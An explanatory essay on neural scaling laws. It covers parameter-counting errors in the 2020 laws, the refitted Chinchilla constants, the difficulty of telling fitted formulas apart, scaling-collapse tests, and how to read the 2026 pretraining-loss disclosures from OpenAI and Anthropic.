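| Parameters without embeddings | Share of all parameters in embeddings | Local exponent for the best model size |
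|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | 0.51 |

Moving up this curve, the exponent falls from nearly 1 to about one half, as in a crossover between two physical regimes, even though nothing about how the models learn changes. When Pearce and Song simulated training runs over the 2020 range of model sizes and fitted one straight line, they got exponents of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

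A straight line, like a bend, can be an artefact of measurement. The counting error may also explain why the 2020 loss curve looked so straight. The simulated losses included a floor, so they should have curved on log-log axes. But they lay close to a pure power law when plotted against compute without the embeddings, over the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to counting than Porian and colleagues do, partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88. Both teams rule out learning-rate decay as the main cause, and both worked with small models, where the errors were largest. These errors shrink at larger scales because the embeddings and the output layer become a negligible share of the model, and a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training.

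### The refitted Chinchilla constants

The Chinchilla law contained a mistake of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 245 training runs from one of the original charts, reading each model's size and compute from a point's position and its loss from the point's colour. They set aside five outliers with very little training text and refitted the formula to the rest:

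L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The floor is 0.12 higher than the original 1.693, and the exponent for data rises from 0.285 to 0.366. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and that the resulting small numbers made it stop before it had found the best constants. Early stopping also explains the implausibly narrow interval they gave for the exponent for the best model size, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying this interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs, while the original team had somewhat more than 400.

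Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to the published 0.28 added a further error and raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97

The original constants give 1.92, or 1.94 if the constants are rounded. The table extends the comparison to other model sizes, using 20 tokens per parameter and the unrounded constants.

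| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 2.17 | 0.02 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.05 |
| 700 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.08 |
| 7 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 | 0.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.12 |

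The two formulas agree over the range where Hoffmann and colleagues trained models and diverge beyond it. Suppose the refitted constants are right but a developer uses the original ones. A model trained with 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations would then have a loss 0.08 nats above the forecast. The developer would have expected only 0.11 nats of reducible loss to remain at that scale, so the gap would look like a serious slowdown even though the loss had followed the refitted formula exactly.

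The practical advice still held after the correction and became more consistent. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the results of the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. The refitted constants imply about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

The advice is also fairly robust to mistakes in the inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the models' parameter counts in four ways and found that the main results withstood sizeable changes. The results were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as leaving out the embeddings, which could create a false trend in the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

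### The claim that scaling laws had collapsed

These old errors became news in July 2026, when the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) published *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* (roughly, "OpenAI's downfall: a bug in the original scaling law, and a trillion in computing burned for nothing"). The article drew on a blog post by Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher. Readers could easily conclude that the scaling laws themselves had collapsed.

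The 2020 rule for dividing compute failed, and Hoffmann and colleagues had replaced it four years earlier. The error probably wasted a great deal of computing, but it was not evidence that loss had stopped falling with scale. After Porian and colleagues tuned their models properly, the loss followed a power law with a floor. Another model, trained with about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, reached a loss of 2.943, in line with the trend from smaller budgets.

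The article also blames the wrong part of the method, arguing that the falling learning rate flattened the loss curves and made more data look useless. But in the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the best runs used no more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5 per cent. Another widely repeated claim is that models learn grammar 50 to 100 times as efficiently from French as from English. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, a response on a personal website, traced that claim to a reader's comment under a blog post.

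### Formulas that fit equally well

Even perfect measurements may not show which formula is right, because many curves look alike when the loss changes so little. Under the 2020 exponent of 0.050, a hundred-million-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by a factor of only 2.5.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that a team trains five models and measures these losses, with compute in arbitrary units:

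| Compute | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.83 | 2.69 | 2.54 | 2.42 |

The next table gives the best fit for a logarithm, a power law and a power law with a floor. It also includes a fourth fit, in which the team fixes the floor at 1.70 because it trusts an outside estimate. The last column shows each fit extrapolated a hundredfold.

| Formula | Fitted curve | Largest miss on the five points | Forecast at compute 10,000 |
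|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 2.986 − 0.290·log₁₀ C | 0.014 | 1.83 |
| Power law | 2.993·C^(−0.0467) | 0.007 | 1.95 |
| Power law with a floor | 1.06 + 1.94·C^(−0.077) | 0.007 | 2.01 |
| Power law with the floor fixed at 1.70 | 1.70 + 1.31·C^(−0.128) | 0.015 | 2.10 |

Every curve passes within 0.015 of every point, about half a per cent of the loss, yet the forecasts differ by 0.27. The gap is even larger in compute, since the last formula predicts a loss of 2.10 at 10,000 units and the logarithm predicts it at about 1,100. If the team had chosen the logarithm and then measured 2.10 at 10,000 units, it might have announced that scaling had broken down, even though the result matched the last formula's forecast.

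One extra run at a compute of 1,000 would help more than a better fitting method. The four curves predict losses of 2.12, 2.17, 2.20 and 2.24 there, and the gaps between these predictions are larger than the curves' errors on the original points.

The same uncertainty arises within a single formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest measured compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic constants gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

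Part of that spread came from careless fitting. The usual method starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result, but a better fit may exist. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search that guarantees none does, and found that the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. Even thorough fitting leaves some ambiguity. In an artificial data set, two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute. These are the extremes among acceptable curves, not the most likely outcomes, so they show how far a measured loss could differ from one published curve without contradicting the formula.

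A high R² doesn't help much in choosing between formulas. On one data set in *Skaling*, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995 and a competing formula had 0.998. But when both were used to predict the losses of larger models, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large.

The choice of runs matters as much as the choice of formula. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of training text always grow together, and the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested fits made at one fixed ratio on models trained at other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for the 2020 formula. A developer who moved from 20 tokens per parameter to several hundred could therefore see a false break because the earlier runs never varied the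 ratio.

### Standards from other sciences

Scientists in other fields have also had to deal with doubtful power laws. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed statistical tests for power laws and applied them to 24 data sets, from city populations to earthquake sizes. They ruled out a power law for seven of the data sets. For most of the others, a different curve was also plausible.

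"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" presents methods for testing power laws in distributions, such as the share of cities above a given population. A neural scaling law instead relates one measured quantity to another, so the paper's formulas for estimating an exponent don't carry over, but three of its principles do. Researchers should estimate where the power law begins instead of assuming that it covers all the data. They should check whether the data deviate from the fitted law by more than chance would produce, for example by fitting the law to simulated data that follow it and comparing the deviations. They should also compare the law with plausible alternatives, because another formula may fit just as well even when the law passes the second check.

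Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter suggested a simpler rule of thumb in 2012. A power law should hold over at least a hundredfold range on both axes, and should ideally have a mechanism behind it. The neural laws easily cover that range in compute. They can't cover it in total loss, because with an exponent of 0.050 a hundredfold reduction would take 10⁴⁰ times the compute. Reducible loss falls faster, but with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15 the same reduction would still take about 10¹³ times the compute.

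Failing this test means that a straight line on a plot of total loss is weak evidence for a power law in particular, as the invented example showed, but it doesn't make the neural laws false. Passing it wouldn't be conclusive either, since Kleiber's law passes easily and still turned out to be curved.

Outsiders often lack the information to run even these checks. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a fitted law.

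| Information provided | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
| Description of how they measured performance | 29 |
| Description of how they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured results or saved models | 17 |

Of the 51 papers, 15 didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute, and that choice was the largest source of error for Kaplan and colleagues. Most papers that reported the number of data points behind each fit used fewer than 50, and the fewest was four. Only 13 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can safely be extended beyond its data.

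### Scaling collapse

Most scaling studies keep only the final loss of each training run and discard the thousands of earlier measurements. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole loss curve. Its method resembles finite-size scaling, in which curves for magnets of different sizes coincide after rescaling.

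Let T be the number of tokens in a model's full training run and x the fraction completed so far. The rescaled loss is

ℓ(x) = (L(x·T) − E)/(L(T) − E)

The researcher subtracts the floor from the loss, then divides by the reducible loss at the end of the same run. Every rescaled curve must therefore end at 1, but the definition doesn't require the curves to agree before then. When the curves for models of different sizes do coincide, researchers call it scaling collapse. "Collapse" here means that the curves fall on top of one another, not that scaling fails.

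The Chinchilla formula explains why this should happen. In compute-optimal training, the parameter term and the data term stay in a fixed ratio at every scale. If r is the data term divided by the parameter term at the end of training, and β is the exponent for data, then

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1)

The expression no longer depends on the model's size. With the original Chinchilla exponents, r is 1.21 and β is 0.28, so a model a tenth of the way through its training should have 1.50 times its final reducible loss, and one halfway through should have 1.12 times. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate. A declining rate changes the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues found that the change is nearly the same for every model size.

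The tests used Transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, trained to predict either small artificial images or chess moves, and simpler networks trained to reproduce a mathematical function. The curves coincided in all three cases. With a declining learning rate, the differences between model sizes were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of a single model for as much as the last half of training. This is possible because a run whose loss is slightly high by chance at one moment tends to stay high until the end, so dividing by its own final loss cancels much of the excess.

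The method detected bad settings that barely affected the final losses. In one test, the team gave every network the same learning rate instead of adjusting it to the network's width. Among the smaller networks, the final losses nearly matched those of properly adjusted networks, but the rescaled curves no longer coincided. In another test, the team made the training text grow slightly too fast with model size, using an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.02. The final losses got only a little worse, but the rescaled curves clearly separated.

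Researchers can also use collapse to test their estimate of the floor. When Qiu and colleagues subtracted a value far from the fitted one, the curves moved apart. A researcher who can't decide between two floors from the final losses can therefore check which one makes the whole curves agree.

The test can't identify a real break by itself. Qiu and colleagues proved that their rescaling can work across all sizes only if the best reducible loss follows a power law in compute. If the exponent changed at some scale, the curves would stop coinciding there, but a badly set learning rate would have the same effect. If retuning the larger models brings their curves back into line, the bend was a training fault, but if careful retuning fails, a real change becomes more likely.

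Researchers also have to compare loss curves from models trained in similar ways. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a study of language-model families, identifies three things that set the shape of a loss curve: the number of tokens per parameter, the learning-rate schedule, and how long the optimiser retains the influence of earlier adjustments. The curve of a model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter shouldn't match that of one trained on 20, so a mismatch between them doesn't indicate a fault.

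### A checklist for a reported bend

A reported bend deserves belief only if it survives the following checks, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. **Allow for a floor.** Fit the smaller runs with a floor included, and see whether the larger ones still depart from the curve.
2. **Recount the compute and the parameters.** Include the embeddings and the output layer, then leave them out. The apparent break in AdamW's loss curve, described in the previous section, disappeared under a different count.
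3. **Consider rival fits.** Work out the forecasts of every formula and set of constants that fits the smaller runs about equally well. The new loss should fall outside their whole range, not just miss one published curve.
4. **Check the text.** Use the same tokenizer and held-out text for every model, and find out how much of the training text was repeated or redundant.
5. **Compare the rescaled loss curves.** If they separate, note the model size at which this begins and whether the ratio of tokens to parameters changed there.
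6. **Retune the models on both sides of the bend.** Small models need as much care as large ones. Porian and colleagues found that poor settings had raised the loss at small scales by up to 0.5 nats per correction, which makes the early part of a curve too steep and the later part look like a slowdown.
7. **Repeat the runs.** The departure should exceed the variation between random starting points, and it should appear at more than one scale beyond the bend.
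8. **Get another team to look for it.** A different group, with its own code and data, should find the bend where the proposed cause predicts it.

There is always another setting to try, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how much retuning would settle the matter. Porian and colleagues used 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations to search for good settings, somewhat more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ needed for a scaling experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule. A university can run such a search at small scale. A developer whose largest run costs hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to repeat it with several settings and random starting points, so the most expensive checks will usually be missing at the largest scales, where a bend would matter most.

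## What the loss curves of the largest models show

A developer who can't afford to repeat a large training run can still use it to test a scaling law, by forecasting the final loss before the run has produced any results. If the forecast is based on much smaller models and the large model's loss matches it, the law has held across that difference in scale. Few developers have published such forecasts. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have each provided a second kind of evidence by publishing the losses of their own models, including some they haven't released.

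### Losses forecast in advance

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on internal code that it had kept out of training. It fitted a power law with a floor to those losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute without using any results from that run, and the final loss fell on the curve. The report gives the form of the curve but not its constants or the size of the error.

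With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to a quarter. If the exponent had dropped to 0.05 for the last tenfold increase, GPT-4 would have finished with 26 per cent more reducible loss than forecast. A break that sharp would probably have been visible, but a smaller one, or one just before the end, might not have been.

In January 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a similar test. It used training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict the losses of its models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, and concluded that small experiments could accurately predict the losses of models trained with about 1,000 times the compute.

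Later that year, Meta used training runs of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations to forecast the best size for Llama 3. It calculated that, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. Meta also forecast loss, but only on the correct answers to a set of school science questions, and used that forecast to predict a test score. The prediction was for a model trained with 3,800 times as many operations as the largest small run, and it slightly underestimated the finished model's score. Researchers working on OLMo 2, an open family of models, also used small models to predict the performance of versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but again on benchmark questions.

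These successful forecasts are good evidence up to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the first two are better evidence for ordinary text and code than the last two. The record may omit failures, though, because a developer whose forecast failed would have had little reason to publish it.

### The "wall" reports of late 2024

The first prominent claims that scaling had stopped working at the largest scale came from the press. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI, December 2024) summarises them. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. Google hadn't released a new model of its largest size for a year.

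None of the reports, as the article summarises them, included a loss or a forecast. "Disappointing" could have meant that the loss was above the fitted curve. It could equally have meant that the loss was on the curve but the model was less useful than people had hoped, or that it was useful but too expensive to sell. The last possibility is plausible because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat Opus on a number of benchmarks.

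The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic had held it back to generate training data for Sonnet and help judge Sonnet's answers. This report also came from unnamed insiders, and no published loss supports it, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the stories it contradicted.

The stories spread well beyond the industry. By January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) was citing growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, and based its policy analysis on it.

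OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its loss on OpenAI's code became public only in November 2026. It was 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, more than twice as much, so the reported slowdown in progress was real, at least by this measure. Whether the slowdown was a departure from the scaling law depends on GPT-4.5's compute and the loss OpenAI expected, and OpenAI has published neither.

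GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was focusing on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 wasn't a test of scaled-up pretraining.

| Report or estimate | Origin | Measurements published since |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 | The Information | GPT-4.5's loss is 0.034 below GPT-4's |
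| A Gemini model fell short of expectations | Bloomberg | None |
| Claude 3.5 Opus was late | Bloomberg | None |
| Claude 3.5 Opus scaled as expected | SemiAnalysis | None |
| GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI | No compute figures; the base models up to GPT-5.2 had losses close to GPT-4's |

### The two disclosures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a plot of the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. The test text is again the company's internal code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge pretraining, but he warned that it is a poor guide to models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

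Jared Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The fullest published list of values from both companies' charts is in a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three powerful internal models"). The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released that model on 9 November 2026.

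The last column of the first table shows each loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
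| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
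| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude's lower numbers therefore don't mean that it predicts text better. Losses below 1 are also consistent with the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, because that floor applies to a different collection of text. Computer code, for example, is much easier to predict than prose because it is full of repeated names and fixed syntax.

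Microsoft's losses can be compared with OpenAI's because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer. Soon after Pachocki's post, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base.

The irreducible loss can't be higher than a loss some model has reached, so on OpenAI's code it is at most 0.732 nats. GPT-4o therefore had at least 0.172 nats left to gain in 2024, when people were asking whether pretraining had run its course. On Anthropic's data, at least 28 per cent of Claude 1's loss was reducible. Both models still had predictable structure to learn, so a lack of it isn't what slowed progress in those years.

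OpenAI's plot nevertheless contains a long plateau. The base model of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Within a year of GPT-5.2, the loss had fallen by more than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But in December 2025 the plot would have looked like strong evidence that pretraining had stopped working, since only GPT-4.5 was clear of the line.

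The models in the plateau may have similar losses because they share their pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's is only 0.002 lower. OpenAI probably built all three on the same base model or closely related ones, and got its gains in that period from reinforcement learning, which the base model's loss doesn't measure. IT之家, another Chinese outlet, also notes this pattern in the three Claude Sonnets of 2024 and early 2025. Equal losses from models that share their pretraining don't show what a larger pretraining run would have achieved.

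Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the OpenAI plot as confirmation that pretraining kept working while it was out of fashion. This is a fair reading for 2026. For 2023 to 2025, the plot is better evidence that OpenAI had released few models with stronger pretraining than that such models would have followed the scaling law.

### Possible distortions

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer to one with roughly twice the vocabulary. This allows longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose the new tokens were 4 per cent longer on this code. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.946 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be an improvement of more than 4 per cent. Some readers of the plot have asked whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, the early part of the plateau is flatter than it should be, and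 the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 understates the gain. But a single change of tokenizer in 2024 couldn't explain the fall in 2026, which continues across several models. Measuring loss per byte would avoid the problem, and Microsoft has suggested doing so for comparisons between companies.

Toby Ord has raised the more general concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. The most likely cause would be the choice of test text. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will have a lower loss on OpenAI's code even if it is no better at predicting anything else. Pachocki concedes the general point in the warning about GPT-2. Raschka gives the proportion of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

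Loss could also fall for a reason unrelated to general ability. If earlier models wrote part of the test set, a newer model trained on similar output would predict that part unusually well. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, but no one has shown that this effect matters here.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. This matters less when comparing models, because they all predict the same text, so a hard passage raises all the losses together and largely cancels out of the differences. The fall of 0.14 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is very unlikely to be chance, though a fall of 0.002, such as the one from GPT-4o to o3, could be.

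Two results count against the view that the gains are purely an artefact. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base comfortably beat GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's code, so the gains aren't confined to models that OpenAI trained. Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, on different data. Neither result is conclusive, because Microsoft works closely with OpenAI, and both Microsoft and Anthropic have strong reasons to train on a lot of code. A better test would be to run the same series of base models on old novels or court records and see whether the curve keeps its shape.

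### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replotted OpenAI's data two days after the post appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for this speedup is roughly four to ten times.

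This is a break in a fitted curve, but it isn't the kind of break that the formula of Caballero and colleagues describes, because the horizontal axis is the date. To see what the difference means, let k stand for the efficiency of a developer's methods, so that a run with compute C does as well as one with k·C operations would have done using the old methods. The product k·C is called effective compute. The scaling law becomes

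L = E + K·(k·C)^(−a)

If effective compute grows at a rate g a year (the yearly change in its natural logarithm), then the loss changes each year by

dL/dt = −a·R·g

where R is the reducible loss. A sevenfold change of slope can come from g alone. The exponent a and the floor E, which define the law, may not have changed at all.

The formula requires a floor and an exponent, and OpenAI has published neither for its code. If, purely for illustration, the floor is 0.5 and the exponent is Chinchilla's 0.15, the slope before 2026 implies that effective compute grew by about 45 per cent a year, and the slope afterwards implies that it grew about 25-fold a year. Ord combined Epoch AI's estimates for the industry and got twelvefold growth a year. On these assumptions, the earlier period is at least as strange as the later one, since OpenAI's released base models improved far more slowly than the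 industry's trend and then quickly closed part of the gap.

That agrees with an account by gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that the kink needs no new cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the next five or six months left time for one more large run, or several overlapping ones, on computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is certain.

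Pachocki's post gives a similar explanation. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

A general change in how models learn should appear in Anthropic's curve too. The values 机器之心 lists give only limited support for its description of that curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at a rate of 0.022 a year over the next seven months, to Fable 5.2. The sharp downturn depends on the internal models. With November's internal model as the end point, the rate is 0.043 a year, about double the earlier one, but this compares an unreleased model with released ones, which usually appear some time after their training ends.

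The same caution applies to OpenAI's internal model, whose loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the same month. At METR's later rate, this is a lead of about ten weeks.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models followed different paths. In METR's fit, nearly two thirds of the fall in OpenAI's curve since GPT-4 came after February 2026, while about a sixth of the fall in Claude's curve since Claude 1 came after April. If a new regime of learning had begun at a particular scale, both curves should have bent, unless the companies reached that scale at different times. A stall and recovery at OpenAI is a simpler explanation for the difference.

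A dozen or so points also leave the shape uncertain, because a single large jump followed by ordinary progress can look much like a change of slope. dprkay (2026) raised this point in *dprkay's Shortform* about METR's separate chart of Anthropic's benchmark scores, where a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a milder steepening fitted quite well.

### More compute or better methods

A developer can lower the loss by increasing C in the formula for effective compute, which moves the model along the curve, or by increasing k, which shifts the whole curve. Only increasing C tests the scaling law. It is unknown how much each contributed to the lower loss of OpenAI's models, which is why Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

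Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports the statement and his view that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses only five times the compute that Ord estimates for GPT-4, a model from early 2023. Under the Chinchilla law, five times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

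Working inside Anthropic, METR researchers examined company data over about 11 weeks and judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. But in the exact wording, which dprkay quotes, METR ruled out only an acceleration in the scaling of training compute. Compute could have kept growing at its old pace and contributed as much as before, while something else caused the faster improvement.

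The best public attempt to separate the sources of efficiency is much smaller in scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection to estimate how much compute each year's improvements saved. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to far larger ones such as Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select the most useful pages.

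With 10¹⁹ operations, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and better model recipes the same effect as 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement barely interacted, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Together, they were equivalent to 44 times the compute over six years, or nearly a doubling every year. If a gain of that size carried over to loss with the Chinchilla exponent, it would remove about 43 per cent of the reducible loss with no extra compute.

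There are good reasons not to apply the figures directly to Claude or GPT-6. The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Very strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. They also point out that many improvements to model recipes mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or saving memory, and tests with small models don't measure that benefit.

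Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because they didn't consider loss on a fixed text a fair comparison between models trained on different data. OpenAI and Anthropic make that comparison in their disclosures. Their newer models were trained on different text from their older ones, so some of the fall in loss may reflect a closer match between the training text and the test text.

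### The unknown floor

Pachocki lists the floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, since no one knows how much of OpenAI's code is inherently unpredictable.

The table shows how much the assumed floor matters. For each of three possible floors, it gives the increase in effective compute that each step would have required under the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15. The steps begin at GPT-4o to avoid the change of tokenizer.

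| Assumed floor | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra to the internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 4.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 11 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1,200 times | 74 times |

If the loss floor is low, the drop in loss during 2026 is modest, and a few times more compute and somewhat better methods could explain it. If the floor is 0.7, the drop would be extraordinary, and the last step looks implausible because the two models date from the same month. That is a reason to doubt either that the floor is so high or that the exponent is so small. The exponent comes from web text and could be quite different for code.

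The second column contains the only hint of a shortfall in the record. Even with the floor at 0.732, the highest value that the internal model's loss allows, GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o corresponds to only about 3.3 times the effective compute. Observers generally assumed that GPT-4.5 used much more than that. The exponent on OpenAI's code may be smaller than 0.15, or GPT-4o's more efficient methods may have made up for much of its smaller size. The run may also have had faults that OpenAI later fixed, as gw's account of two years of trouble with pretraining would suggest. A true break at that scale would also fit, but later models would then have had to either make up for it with better methods alone or get past it. OpenAI could narrow these possibilities by publishing GPT-4.5's compute and the loss it had forecast for the model.

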